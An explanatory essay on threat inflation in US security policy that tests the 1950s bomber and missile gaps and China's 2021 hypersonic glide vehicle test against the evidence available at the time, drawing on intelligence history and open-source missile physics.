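# Threat inflation from the missile gap to claims of a US-China military AI gap

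## What is threat inflation, and how does it differ from an honest mistake?

Threat inflation means presenting a rival's capability or intent as greater than the available evidence supports. The term came into popular use after the Iraq war of 2003, but the practice is older. In the 1950s, American estimates of Soviet forces included bombers and missiles that the Soviet Union had not built, and Americans called the supposed Soviet leads the bomber gap and the missile gap. Since 2017, American officials, commissions and technology companies have warned that the United States is losing, or may soon lose, a military AI race with China. Such a warning can be sound, inflated or an honest mistake, and each conclusion requires different evidence.

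The Chinese side of the supposed race is the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's main military force, which despite its name includes a navy and an air force as well as an army. "Military AI" is a loose label for several technologies, and a country can lead in one while trailing in another. They include decision-support systems, which are software that gathers data and proposes assessments, targets or plans to a commander. They also include programs that pick out ships or vehicles in satellite images, drones that steer themselves, swarms of drones that coordinate with one another, and tools for attacking or defending computer networks. The label also covers autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action.

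### Evidence and outcome

Thrall and Cramer (2009), in *American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear*, define threat inflation as an attempt by elites to create concern beyond what "a disinterested analysis would justify". They admit that several contributors to their volume find the definition imperfect. One difficulty is that "attempt" ties the term to motive, which is hard to prove. It is easier to check whether a claim went beyond the evidence its author had.

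Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, offers four tests for separating threat inflation from "ordinary conservatism", the habit of leaning towards the safe side when the evidence is ambiguous. A claim that meets any one of them counts as inflation:

- It goes beyond the range that disinterested experts would find plausible.
- It belongs to a run of worst-case assertions about questions that have little to do with one another. Innocent errors on unrelated questions should scatter, some high and some low.
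- Its author holds alarming intelligence to a lower standard of proof than reassuring intelligence.
- It rests on circular logic. Kaufmann's example is the Bush administration's use of Saddam Hussein's hostile intentions as evidence that he had weapons of mass destruction, and of those weapons as evidence of his intentions.

None of these tests requires anyone to know how things turned out. An overestimate, by contrast, is an estimate that proves too high, whether or not the evidence justified it at the time. In *War and Misperception*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1988) wrote that a historian can compare a perception with what later proved true or ask how reasonable the inference was on the information then available, and that the two methods often give different answers. His example is Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the British Foreign Office who concluded soon after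 Hitler took power that Germany would rearm as fast as it could. Vansittart was right, but Jervis doubts that he had reasoned better, or from more evidence, than the officers who disagreed with him. Jervis (1968) had made the same point in *Hypotheses on Misperception* about Churchill and Chamberlain, who both fitted each German move into what they already believed. He added that, at the moment of decision, the view that later proves wrong may have as much evidence behind it as the correct one, or more.

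A claim can be inflated and still turn out to be true. An admiral who announces, without evidence, that a rival has a silent submarine has inflated the threat even if the submarine turns up a year later. An analyst who reasons carefully from thin reports to a figure twice the real one has made an honest mistake. Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a study by two former CIA analysts, treats the missile estimates of the 1950s as honest mistakes, calling them "reasonable, although erroneous". It does not clear everyone, however, since it also lists biased analysis among the causes of the scare.

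An estimate is harder to judge by its outcome when it is a probability. Jervis points out that if an analyst gives a 90 percent chance that a rival will build a weapon and the rival does not build it, that one case cannot show that the judgment was wrong. It takes a long series of such forecasts to find out whether about 90 percent of them come true.

Realist scholars, who explain states' behaviour by their need for security in a world without a higher authority, raise a more basic objection. As Thrall and Cramer summarise it, leaders can never be sure what a rival intends, so they plan for the worst, and usually nobody can tell at the time which worst cases are implausible. On this view, much of what is called threat inflation is ordinary disagreement that hindsight has settled. The objection is strong against Kaufmann's appeal to disinterested experts, who may not exist or may not agree,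 but much weaker against his tests for double standards and circular reasoning, which a reader can apply without knowing anything about the rival.

Thrall and Cramer give three explanations for threat inflation besides the realist one. Psychological accounts point to unconscious errors, such as attributing a rival's arms purchases to its aggressive character and one's own to circumstances. Constructivist accounts trace a sense of threat to national identity and shared beliefs. Domestic accounts focus on who gains from alarm in elections, budgets and bureaucratic contests. Rosenberg (2025), in *The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics*, describes persuasion by fear as a long tradition in both American parties, with China as one of two examples. The explanations overlap, since a person with a motive to exaggerate may sincerely believe the claim. This is another reason to judge the claim by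 its evidence rather than by the speaker's sincerity.

### National Intelligence Estimates

National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs) are the most formal American judgments of foreign threats. Each one gives the US intelligence agencies' joint written view of a national security question. *Intelligence Estimates* (Best 2010), a guide for members of Congress, explains how the agencies produce them. The National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts under the Director of National Intelligence, circulates terms of reference that set the main questions and divide the drafting. One or more analysts write a draft, and officials from all the agencies work through it. The agency heads and the Director then consider the result before it goes to the president, senior policymakers and the intelligence committees of Congress. In the 1950s, before the Council existed, the CIA's Board of National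 Estimates was in charge of this work.

An agency that disagrees with an estimate can record its own view, traditionally in a footnote. The Council on Foreign Relations' *National Intelligence Estimates* describes two dissents from the October 2002 estimate on Iraq that later became well known. The State Department's intelligence bureau saw too little evidence that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program, and doubted that a shipment of aluminium tubes was meant for enriching uranium. The Air Force's intelligence director thought it unlikely that Iraq was developing its drones to spread biological agents. Most of the estimate's key judgments were later discredited. Counting the agencies for and against a judgment is a poor guide to whether it is right, because a dissenting agency may know more about the subject than the majority does. Dissenters are not always more cautious, either.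 During the missile scare, Air Force intelligence insisted on higher figures than the CIA's.

The process has weaknesses that affect any later argument about a "gap". Bargaining among sixteen agencies can produce "lowest common denominator" language, according to the Belfer Center's *National Intelligence Estimates*. An NIE also covers only the foreign side. Best stresses that it is not a net assessment, which compares American and foreign forces directly. Anyone who uses an NIE to claim that the United States is behind must have taken the information about American forces from another source.

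The Iraq estimate also shows how an overestimate and threat inflation can occur together. The agencies overestimated the threat when they wrongly judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was reviving its nuclear program. Whether they also went beyond their evidence is disputed. The Senate Intelligence Committee found in 2004 that most of the major key judgments were overstated or lacked support in the underlying reports. Jervis (2010), in *Why Intelligence Fails*, is less critical. He rejects the common explanation that political pressure produced the estimate, calls the analysts' inferences "not unreasonable", and argues that better work would have made the judgments less certain without reversing them. The two views overlap, since the analysts may have made a fair best guess but held it with too much confidence. According to the Belfer Center, one mechanism the Senate committee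 identified was "layering", in which analysts built on earlier judgments without carrying over the doubts attached to them.

The administration then went further than the agencies, telling the public that Hussein could not be deterred. As Kaufmann notes, the agencies had judged in the same estimate that he was unlikely to make an unprovoked attack on the United States with such weapons. Kaufmann concludes that the exaggeration came from top officials choosing intelligence for its political usefulness, not from agency mistakes. His case is strong on deterrence, where officials contradicted the agencies, but his account of the weapons themselves is harder to reconcile with the Senate's findings. In *Selling the Market Short?*, Krebs and Kaufmann (2005) disagree about what part open public debate played in the decision for war.

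### Five ways in which estimates run high

An estimate can come out too high without anybody lying. Five habits push it upward, and the example given for each is invented.

Analysts, or the people who quote them, may drop a qualifier and present what a rival could do as what it will do. For example, they may report that a rival will build ten frigates a year when ten is the most its shipyard has room to build. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* traces this habit well past the 1950s. In a 1999 National Intelligence Estimate on missile threats, the agencies gave both "most likely" and "could" projections, but they opened the key points with what Iran could test.

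A second way to overstate a threat is to compare a rival's future force with one's own present or planned force. For example, a minister might compare the 400 tanks a neighbour may own in 2035 with the 300 his own army owns today. Even figures for the same year may not be comparable, because one's own figure is a budgeted plan that the government will probably raise if the danger grows, while the rival's is a projection with a wide margin of error. Bird and Bird trace the missile gap to such a comparison, between programmed American strength and prospective Soviet strength.

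Some sources gain from a high figure, as when a company that sells anti-drone guns supplies the government's only count of enemy drones. The Arms Control Association observes that governments seeking the best technical judgment of foreign missile defenses often hire firms that could win the contracts to defeat those defenses. A chapter from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues more generally that expansive foreign policies spread their costs thinly over the public and concentrate their benefits on a few interest groups, which then inflate threats to promote themselves. A figure from an interested source may still be correct, and the people who sell a technology are often the ones who understand it best. The practical answer is to look for a second source with nothing to gain.

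Analysts may also believe a rival's boasts. For example, a general might claim at a parade that his new missile cannot miss, and a foreign ministry might repeat the claim in its threat assessment. Potential enemies usually have a reason to exaggerate their weapons, since even a weapon that doesn't exist can deter people who believe it does. The Arms Control Association calls this bias so obvious that people often overlook it.

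The last is mirror-imaging, the assumption that a rival will act as one's own side would. An analyst whose own navy would rush any successful torpedo into service assumes that a rival navy has done the same after testing one. Mirror-imaging can also lead analysts to underestimate a threat. Jervis quotes Sherman Kent, the long-serving chairman of the Board of National Estimates, on why the CIA failed to foresee the Soviet missiles in Cuba: "we could not believe that Khrushchev could make such a mistake." Kent's analysts had apparently expected Moscow to weigh the risks as they did.

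In 1968, Jervis proposed that leaders tend to see other states as more hostile than they are, and also as more centralized and better coordinated, which makes scattered projects look like a single plan. He offered both ideas as hypotheses drawn from historical cases, without counting cases. He added that leaning towards suspicion may still be sensible if missing a real enemy would do more harm than a needless arms race.

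### Four kinds of gap claim

A gap claim is a statement that one state trails another, or soon will, in a named military capability. "China is ahead in military AI" is too vague to test until the speaker says what kind of lead they mean.

| Gap in | What the claim asserts | Evidence that bears on it | What that evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | The rival has a better system or method | Test results, research, inspected equipment | Whether any regular unit has it |
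| Fielded numbers | The rival has more working systems in units that train with them | Imagery, delivery records, exercises | How good the systems are |
| Rate of progress | The rival is improving faster | The same measurement at several dates | Who is ahead now, and whether the pace will last |
| Ambition | The rival aims to lead | Plans, speeches, budgets | Whether the plan will work |

Bird and Bird describe the missile gap as a belief that the Soviet Union was developing long-range missiles "earlier, in greater numbers, and with far more capability" than the United States. These are three separate claims, though speakers often treat them as one. A successful test flight is good evidence for the first but almost no evidence of how many missiles are ready to fire.

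Rates of progress mislead in a similar way, because even a few additions to a small force are a large percentage increase. Suppose a rival went from 10 combat drones to 20 last year, against a state that has 200. The rival has doubled its force and still has a tenth of the other's. If it keeps doubling and the other state buys nothing, it passes 200 in the fourth year, with 320. If the doubling stops after two years, it has 80. The two forecasts differ only in how long they assume the doubling will last, which last year's figure doesn't show.

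Ambition is the easiest of the four to document because governments publish their plans, but it is the weakest evidence for the other three. A strategy paper with a target date shows what a government wants, and governments also set such targets when they believe they are behind.

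## What did the United States build because it overestimated Soviet forces?

The United States armed quickly while its estimates of Soviet bombers and missiles were too high, but those estimates did not necessarily cause the buildup. Several of the best-known weapons were in development before the missile scare began. Critics of threat inflation often cite the bomber and missile gaps as proof that a false estimate can set off a crash program, in which a government speeds up a weapon with extra money, overlapping stages or waived steps because it thinks a threat is urgent.

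### Bombers

The B-52, Boeing's long-range jet bomber, is the clearest case of a production plan that rose and fell with an estimate. In the early summer of 1955, Boeing was building about one a week. After weeks of conflicting reports about Soviet air power, Air Force Secretary Harold Talbott announced that production would speed up by 35 percent. TIME magazine reported that this would give the Air Force 500 B-52s by 1958 instead of 1959.

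The Press (1956), a New Zealand newspaper, reported that by June 1956 the Eisenhower administration had raised planned B-52 production to a peak of 20 a month in early 1958. General Curtis LeMay, who led the Air Force's nuclear bomber force, the Strategic Air Command, wanted another $3.8 billion to offset Soviet gains.

Much of the pressure came from the Senate. Stuart Symington, a Democratic senator and former Air Force secretary, opened hearings on air power in April 1956 and heard 100 witnesses. The senators concluded that the Soviet Union already had more heavy jet bombers in operational units than the United States and was building them faster, according to the findings reprinted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Symington Subcommittee’s Airpower Findings* (1957). The Air Force chief of staff told them that his request for about 300 more B-52s had sat with the Joint Chiefs of Staff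 for months. Together the three service chiefs wanted about $48 billion for fiscal 1958, compared with the $35.7 billion the government expected to spend on defense in 1957.

Despite the alarm, Eisenhower's administration held defense spending to about $35 billion, down from $43.7 billion in 1953. When Senate Democrats proposed another $1.16 billion for the Air Force in June 1956, Defense Secretary Charles Wilson called the effort "phony" and said that the Soviet Bison bomber was vastly inferior to the B-52, according to a newspaper report headed *Extra Money Held Unnecessary*. Even the Republicans, the president's own party, made a counter-offer of an additional $500 million.

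In 1957 Wilson declared that American intelligence had overestimated Soviet production, and he cut the planned rate for B-52s to 15 a month. TIME's *Defense Airplane Slowdown* shows that the goal had been 17 before he raised it. He also wanted to wait for an improved B-52. Saving money was probably another reason, because the same order cut the goal for jet tankers, which the magazine thought the Air Force badly lacked. According to the N.Z. Press Association's *U.S. Air Power Criticised*, the trade magazine *Aviation Week* attacked Wilson's budget for stretching out bomber and tanker production and warned that this would weaken the Strategic Air Command for several years. Boeing had been building only about six B-52s a month when Wilson raised the goal to 20, so most of the increase he cancelled had existed only in plans.

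The bomber gap may still have had a lasting effect. Boeing built almost 750 B-52s, about 250 more than Talbott planned for. It is hard to say how many of the extra bombers the United States would have bought anyway, especially since production continued for years after Wilson disowned the estimate.

### Missiles after Sputnik

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket able to carry a warhead from the Soviet Union to the United States, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Bird and Bird count "about a dozen strategic attack programs" that the United States then began to fund or accelerated, all at once. That count includes programs that were already under way, as the six main missile programs show.

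| Missile | Before Sputnik | After Sputnik |
|---|---|---|
| Atlas (ICBM) | Top national priority from 1955; first test flight in June 1957 | Operational in September 1959 |
| Titan (ICBM) | Airframe contract in 1955; cut back in 1957 | Operational in 1962 |
| Thor (intermediate range) | In development from 1955 | Production order in November 1957; bases in Britain |
| Jupiter (intermediate range) | In development from 1955 | Production order in November 1957; bases in Italy and Turkey |
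| Polaris (submarine-launched) | Separate Navy program from late 1956 | Target date moved from 1963 to 1960; first patrol in November 1960 |
| Minuteman (solid-fuel ICBM) | Research and design studies | Development approval in February 1958; first missiles on alert in 1962 |

Only Minuteman became a full development program after Sputnik. Months before the satellite flew, the Symington subcommittee complained that the Pentagon had been late in giving ballistic missiles "overriding priority", which implies that they already had it. Fear of Soviet weapons had helped them get it, but so had a wish to save money and lives. The Naval History and Heritage Command, the US Navy's history office, also traces the nuclear build-up to Eisenhower's determination to avoid another costly land war like Korea.

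The scare probably mattered more for Titan. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Titan began as a source of back-up parts for Atlas, and the Air Force made it a separate weapon system in early 1957. Budget cuts slowed it within months, and critics complained that it doubled the cost of the missile effort without adding much to the country's defense. The program therefore had much to gain from national alarm about Soviet missiles.

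The Air Force memorandum *ICBM Force Objectives* (February 1958) shows that the alarm directly affected planning. Three months earlier, the Gaither Committee, which Eisenhower had appointed, had warned of a coming period of great danger and called for 600 ICBMs. The planners put that figure first among the factors behind their goals for fiscal 1963 and 1964. They also considered how many targets they had to cover, and they did not want to take "unduly large sums" from the bombers before missiles had proved reliable. Some of these other factors would have applied without a missile gap.

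The total defense budget changed less than one would expect from the list of missiles. New defense spending authority rose from $41.1 billion in fiscal 1958 to $42.1 billion in 1959, an increase of less than 3 percent, then fell to $40.2 billion in 1960. Eisenhower accelerated particular weapons but refused a general build-up, and he held the total down by paying for missiles partly with money moved from elsewhere.

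Another problem with blaming the false gap is that the Soviet missile test and the satellite were real, and would have alarmed Americans even if every estimate had been accurate. The estimates added the prospect of a disarming attack. Fred Kaplan, a journalist and historian of nuclear strategy, described this fear in the JFK Library's panel discussion *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*. A single successful rocket could not destroy the American bombers on their bases, but the several hundred Soviet missiles that analysts expected by 1961 might have.

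### Kennedy's expansion

John F. Kennedy had campaigned on the missile gap, and at first his administration acted as though it existed. Shapley (2013) writes in *Promise and Power*, a biography of Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, that Kennedy and McNamara looked for a quick fix and chose to speed up Polaris. Each Polaris submarine carried sixteen missiles and could hide at sea for weeks, out of reach of a surprise attack. The administration ordered the program accelerated on January 30 and again on March 28, 1961.

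Between those two dates, the reason for the hurry began to disappear. In February McNamara told reporters privately that he saw no missile gap, and Kaplan says that by about March senior officials understood that the United States was well ahead. The Soviet Union had four ICBMs in 1961. Yet a 1961 budget review, published by the State Department, proposed adding $2,008 million for fiscal 1962, with $1,088 million for strategic forces and continental air defense. Another $806 million was for limited war, which Kennedy had wanted to prepare for regardless of the missile count. The United States went on to build 41 Polaris submarines with 656 missiles and deploy 1,000 Minutemen.

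In *Politics and Force Levels*, the Australian strategist Desmond Ball explained the size of this force mainly by domestic politics. He argued that the number of missiles came out of bargaining among the White House, McNamara's office, the armed services and Congress, and had little to do with any calculation of what deterrence required. Kennedy had promised more missiles, the Air Force wanted far more than McNamara did, and a low figure would have lost the administration support it needed for other decisions. In Ball's account, 1,000 was a compromise that McNamara could defend against demands for a larger force.

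The opposing explanation is strategic. A country that intends to strike back after a surprise attack must own more missiles than it expects to fire, since some will not survive and others will fail. It must also order them years ahead, before it knows what its rival will have. In *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*, McNamara presented his plans for 1963 to 1967 in strategic terms, calling the forces "requirements" and giving a general basis for their size and a separate case for each weapon. But the memorandum was written to win approval for a budget, so it is better evidence of the arguments officials used than of what determined the number of missiles.

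The historian Timothy Naftali told the JFK Library audience that Kennedy asked McNamara why the United States had to buy so many missiles when the Soviets had fewer than everyone had thought. The answer was that the Soviets might begin a major program tomorrow and be ahead in four years. Naftali calls this answer political, but it was also strategic. An official could believe it and also know that it was the safest thing to tell Congress. On a secret White House recording, McNamara called the missile gap a myth created by "emotionally guided but nonetheless patriotic individuals in the Pentagon".

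The strategic argument explains well why the United States wanted missiles that could survive an attack, and why it did not stop ordering them as soon as the estimates fell. It explains the number of missiles much less well, because a possible future Soviet build-up could have justified 600 Minutemen, 2,000, or a smaller force with factories ready to make more. Ball's account explains the number better because it shows why a round figure between the rival demands was acceptable.

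### The Soviet response

Naftali connects the end of the missile gap to the Cuban missile crisis. In October 1961, the administration had its deputy defense secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, announce in a speech that the United States knew it was ahead. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had boasted about his country's missiles, but he could no longer rely on that bluff to hide its weakness. According to Naftali, records released decades later show that Khrushchev told the Soviet leadership the Americans would now use military strength to extract concessions, as he had done. He responded by putting pressure on the United States around the world, which Naftali believes led to the crisis.

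The records are good evidence of what Khrushchev feared, but they do not establish why he sent missiles to Cuba. He later said that he wanted to protect the island from an American invasion, and he could have had both motives. It is also unclear whether the American build-up was to blame. Khrushchev was reacting to an exposed weakness, and with four ICBMs he would have been weak even if Kennedy had ordered no extra missiles. The Naval History and Heritage Command takes nearly the opposite view of the build-up and credits American nuclear superiority with the peaceful end of the crisis. The Navy had built part of that force and so has an interest in this conclusion, which also ignores the possibility that American superiority helped cause the crisis.

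The evidence that the American expansion caused the later Soviet build-up is even weaker. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had more ICBMs than the United States. Kaplan suggested that the American expansion "may have spurred" the Soviets to match it, but added that others think they would have done so anyway. Some evidence supports the second view. Naftali dates Khrushchev's decision to concentrate military spending on strategic missiles to late 1959, before Kennedy's election. Bird and Bird note that the Soviets were already developing two new ICBMs at that time, which they deployed in some numbers by 1963. So the American expansion did not start the Soviet program, but it may have made it larger. Neither the panel nor the CIA study provides Soviet planning documents that would show how much larger.

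This uncertainty also affects how we judge McNamara's caution. Ordering the Minutemen early was prudent if Moscow would have built its missiles anyway, but it helped create the threat if Moscow built many of them in response.

### After the estimates fell

Wilson could cut the B-52 goal quickly because production had not yet reached it and the president he served had never wanted the increase. It was harder for Kennedy to cut back because he had promised the build-up himself, and the orders were already in place when the intelligence agencies sharply lowered their estimate in September 1961.

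Bird and Bird write that the lower estimate of Soviet missiles gave the government a new basis for deciding what to buy in 1962 and 1963. But officials did not feel safer. Naftali says that they began to see the main Soviet threat as subversion in poorer countries, and in early 1962 they set up a special group on counterinsurgency. The government was also expanding its conventional forces so that it could intervene in those countries, which gave it a new use for military spending within a year of losing the old reason for it.

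Within the missile program, each new debate started from the number of missiles already approved. A mid-1960s memorandum held by the National Security Archive treats the size of the force for 1966 to 1970 as a major open issue, but the option it prices is an increase of 200 Minuteman II missiles. These would cost $1.3 billion over five years, compared with at least $8.9 billion for 200 new bombers. A year later, in *Recommended FY67 71 SRF*, the memorandum on strategic forces for 1967 to 1971, McNamara advised keeping Minuteman at the "previously approved level of 1,000 missiles". He listed how far to improve the missiles as a question for decision, but not whether the country still needed the first 1,000.

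## Did China's 2021 glide vehicle test reveal a hypersonic weapons gap?

In October 2021 the Financial Times reported that China had flown a nuclear-capable hypersonic glide vehicle around the world, and later that month the most senior American officer compared the flight with Sputnik. A hypersonic glide vehicle is an unpowered warhead carrier that manoeuvres through the atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound after a rocket releases it. China fielded such a weapon about six years before the United States did, so part of the gap was real. But Chinese ballistic missiles could already reach the United States, so the test did not make the country newly vulnerable to nuclear attack.

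### The test and the reaction

Sources told the Financial Times that a Long March rocket had carried the glider into low orbit in August, that the glider had missed its target by more than 20 miles, and that China's progress had surprised American intelligence (AFP, *China tested new space capability with hypersonic missile*, 2021). Days after that report, the newspaper wrote that there had been two tests, on July 27 and August 13 (Bloomberg, *China Tested Two Hypersonic Weapons Over Summer, FT Reports*). In November it added that the glider had released a projectile in mid-flight. *Chinese Hypersonic Glider Said to Fire Projectile* (Bugos, 2022) quotes the newspaper as saying that the projectile had "no obvious target of its own".

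General John Hyten, then the second-ranking American officer, confirmed the outline of the test in CBS News' *No. 2 in U.S. military reveals new details about China's hypersonic weapons*. He said the missile went around the world and dropped off a glider, which flew back to China and hit a target there. He answered "Close enough" when asked whether it had struck the right spot.

The orbital part of the flight has a Soviet precedent. An ordinary intercontinental missile sends its warhead in a high arc. A fractional orbital bombardment system (FOBS) instead puts the warhead into a low orbit and brings it down before it has completed a circuit. The Soviet Union developed one in the 1960s and had it in service in the 1970s, according to the Arms Control Association's *China Tested Hypersonic Capability, U.S. Says*, and later abandoned it. The shortest route from Russia or China to the United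 States crosses the Arctic, where American warning radars and missile defenses are concentrated. FOBS was attractive because a weapon in orbit can come from the south instead. The southern route from Beijing to Washington is about 29,000 kilometres, which takes around an hour at orbital speed, roughly twice as long as a ballistic missile takes over the Arctic.

China denied testing a weapon. Caixin's *China Rebuts Report It Tested Nuclear-Capable Hypersonic Missile* (2021) reports that a foreign ministry spokesman called the flight a routine test of whether a spacecraft could be reused. This is hard to reconcile with Hyten's account of an impact. American officials had also hinted at such a weapon before the newspaper wrote about it. The War Zone's *China Tested A Fractional Orbital Bombardment System* notes that in September, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall spoke of possible Chinese strikes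 from space and said that a FOBS was a way "to avoid defenses and missile warning systems". Still, the public evidence on both sides consists of officials' statements.

General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said he was not sure that the test was quite a Sputnik moment but thought it was "very close to that", according to Axios' *Top general* (2021). A week later he was more careful, explaining that Sputnik had been entirely new in 1957, whereas the United States had worked on hypersonic missiles for years (Bertuca, 2021, *Milley says China's 'very significant' hypersonic test creates 'strategic instability'*). Hyten thought the test had created less urgency than Sputnik, and that it should have created more. He also said the new Chinese weapons "look like a first-use weapon", meaning one for a surprise nuclear attack. The Heritage Foundation's *China Delivers a Hypersonic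 Shot Across the Bow* called Milley's comparison perhaps overly dramatic, but concluded that the United States was trailing "badly".

These statements contain two claims of a gap. The first is that China had hypersonic weapons in service and the United States had none. The second is that the new weapons could defeat American warning and deterrence, which depends on how a glider flies.

### How a glider flies

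A ballistic warhead coasts above the atmosphere for most of its flight, along an arc that radar operators can predict once they have tracked part of it. A glider launches on the same kind of rocket but re-enters the atmosphere early, pulls up, and glides for thousands of kilometres, a few tens of kilometres up. It can turn on the way, so the defender stays unsure of its target for longer.

Gliding costs speed. Tracy and Wright (2021), in *Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles*, calculated how much, using flight data from the HTV-2, an experimental American glider. In a steady glide, lift has to carry whatever part of the vehicle's weight its motion around the curved Earth does not offset, and lift always brings drag with it. Their equations therefore give a simple rule for how fast the glider slows down:

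deceleration = (g − v²/r) ÷ (L/D)

Here g is gravity, v the glider's speed, r its distance from the centre of the Earth, and L/D the ratio of lift to drag, which was about 2.6 for the HTV-2. At 6 kilometres per second, the glider loses about 1.6 metres per second every second. At 3 kilometres per second, it loses about 3.2, because its motion offsets less of its weight, so it needs more lift. A glider that starts at 6 kilometres per second loses half its speed over about 6,000 kilometres.

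A ballistic warhead meets almost no drag until the last minute or so of its flight. Over intercontinental distances, a glider is therefore only a little faster than a ballistic missile on its usual high arc, and a little slower than one on a flatter path, known as a depressed trajectory. Tracy and Wright modeled a glider and a warhead of equal weight, launched on the same booster from western Russia to the eastern United States. The glider took 25 minutes, while the warhead took about 30 on the high arc and slightly less than 25 on the depressed trajectory.

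Drag also heats much of the glider's surface to well over 1,000 degrees Celsius, which makes it visible from space. Older American warning satellites can detect infrared sources as faint as about 20 kilowatts per steradian (a measure of power radiated in one direction). Other researchers derived that threshold from the satellites' detection of Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991. Tracy and Wright calculate that a glider starting at 6 kilometres per second stays brighter than this for its first 19 minutes, which cover about three quarters of its maximum range. A newer type of sensor can detect it for nearly the whole glide. Once that sensor loses it, the glider can fly only about 400 kilometres further, or 200 to the side, so the area where it might land is the size of Pennsylvania.

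The officers' worry was justified for ground radar, however, because the Earth's curvature hides a low glider from it until the glider is a few hundred kilometres away.

The calculations have limits. The HTV-2 had a rather poor lift-to-drag ratio, and a better glider would keep its speed for longer. The figures for the newer satellites are based on a hypothetical sensor from a 2004 study, because the real sensors' capabilities are secret. Tracy and Wright also published before the Chinese test and did not model a glider arriving from orbit. Tracy worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that has long criticised American missile programs. But other results support theirs. An earlier analysis by the physicist James Acton put the HTV-2's range at 7,500 kilometres, compared with 7,630 in their model. Chinese engineers calculated an infrared brightness of 105 kilowatts per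 steradian in one band, compared with 113 in their model.

Pentagon officials had given Congress and the public a different impression. In 2019 the head of US Strategic Command told senators that a ballistic missile from Russia took about 30 minutes to arrive and that a hypersonic weapon could take half that time or less. He added that this depended on the launch point, but a ballistic missile fired from the same nearby point would also arrive sooner. In 2020 another official said that hypersonic missiles were at least 20 times dimmer than the targets American satellites could track. Tracy and Wright point out that he compared a glider with a rocket's exhaust plume, when he should have used the faintest object the satellites can see. They think officials shaped such claims to win support for the programs. Their evidence shows that the comparisons misled people, but not that anyone intended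 this.

### Was the United States more vulnerable?

Before the 2021 test, China could already hit the United States with intercontinental ballistic missiles. These included the DF-41, which Army Recognition's *Missile threats against the U.S. to quintuple by 2035* (2026) lists among missiles with ranges of 12,000 kilometres or more. The American defense against such missiles works above the atmosphere, so a glider can pass underneath it. But the United States built that defense with North Korea in mind, and it has only a few dozen interceptors, so China could probably have overwhelmed it with ordinary warheads and decoys.

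Hyten's description of a first-use weapon is more serious, because a successful first strike would have to destroy American nuclear forces before they could retaliate. The miss distance counts against that description, since a warhead that lands 20 miles from a missile silo leaves the silo intact. RUSI's *China’s New Hypersonic Capability* infers from the miss that such systems are mainly for attacking cities, which is a form of retaliation. One early test is weak evidence about the finished weapon, and a more accurate version could attack command centres from a direction that few radars cover. Even then, submarines at sea would survive and could fire back. The Chinese launch would also have been visible to infrared satellites, although their operators might have mistaken it for an ordinary space launch.

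A working Chinese FOBS would give the United States less radar warning and make some attacks harder to interpret, but it would not let China disarm the United States. Hyten's argument combined the glider with the hundreds of missile silos China was building, and the silos are the more important part of it.

China also had a better reason than the United States to want gliders. The Congressional Budget Office's *U.S. Hypersonic Weapons and Alternatives*, published in January 2023, compared the American hypersonic missiles in development with ballistic missiles carrying maneuverable warheads. Both are non-nuclear weapons for striking well-defended targets early in a war. The gliders would probably be no better at reaching their targets unless the enemy had very effective long-range defenses, and no potential American adversary had deployed any. Buying 300 hypersonic missiles and keeping them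 for 20 years would cost $17.9 billion, compared with $13.4 billion for 300 of the ballistic missiles, not counting cost overruns.

The United States has defenses against long-range missiles and may expand them. Tracy and Wright think this is probably why China and Russia develop gliders. If they are right, China leads partly because it had a problem that the United States did not have, and that lead was a weak reason for the United States to build the same weapon.

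### Weapons in service

The gap in fielded weapons is easier to establish. China paraded the DF-17, a medium-range missile that carries a glide vehicle, in 2019. It put the missile into service in 2020, according to the Pentagon's 2024 report on the Chinese military, which Gândul's *Armata SUA a activat prima baterie de rachete hipersonice Dark Eagle* (2026) cites. The United States had nothing comparable in service at the time of the 2021 test. A medium-range missile threatens American bases and ships in the western Pacific, but not American cities.

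Hyten also said that China had carried out hundreds of hypersonic tests in five years and the United States nine. This comparison is harder to interpret because CBS News doesn't define a test, which could be anything from a full flight to a ground experiment. A 2020 Congressional Research Service report, which Tracy and Wright cite, listed at least nine flights of the DF-17's glider and one of a Chinese hypersonic cruise missile. That list covers only publicly known tests, so it doesn't refute Hyten. Both counts are consistent with China testing more than the United States, but they differ greatly on how much more.

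American hypersonic programs predated the test. The Air Force and the Pentagon's research agency had flown the HTV-2 in 2010 and 2011. More than a year before the Chinese flight, the Pentagon drew up a fiscal 2021 budget request that included $3.2 billion for hypersonic weapons, about 3 percent of all defense research and development. The work was well under way when the alarm came, as work on the Atlas missile had been before Sputnik. By late 2026 the United States had four main hypersonic weapons programs.

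| Program | Service | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dark Eagle, a ground-launched glider | Army | First battery declared fielded in November; planned for 2023 |
| Conventional Prompt Strike, the same glider fired from ships and submarines | Navy | First flight tests from a destroyer moved from 2025 to 2027 |
| ARRW, an air-launched glider | Air Force | Purchases began in fiscal 2026 |
| HACM, an air-launched cruise missile | Air Force | Decision on purchases in fiscal 2027 depends on flight tests |

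Dark Eagle shows how loosely officials can use the word "fielded". A unit in Washington state received all the equipment except the missiles in 2021, according to Defense News' *US Army's first hypersonic battery* (2025), and aborted tests then delayed the missiles. The Army missed a second target date in September 2025. According to UA.News' *US Army declares first hypersonic battery ready* (2026), Bloomberg reported in October 2026 that the battery was still not fully fielded, but Lieutenant General Frank Lozano, who runs the program, said on November 19 that it was. Forces News' *Much-delayed Dark Eagle hypersonic long-range missile ready to go, says US General* quotes him as saying, "It is ready to go."

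In March 2026 the Pentagon's testing office said that it would not have enough data until early 2027 to judge whether Dark Eagle would work in combat, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Test Office Needs More Data On New Hypersonic Missile* (2026). Outsiders know even less about China's DF-17. If the DF-17 counts as a working weapon because regular units have it, the same standard should apply to Dark Eagle.

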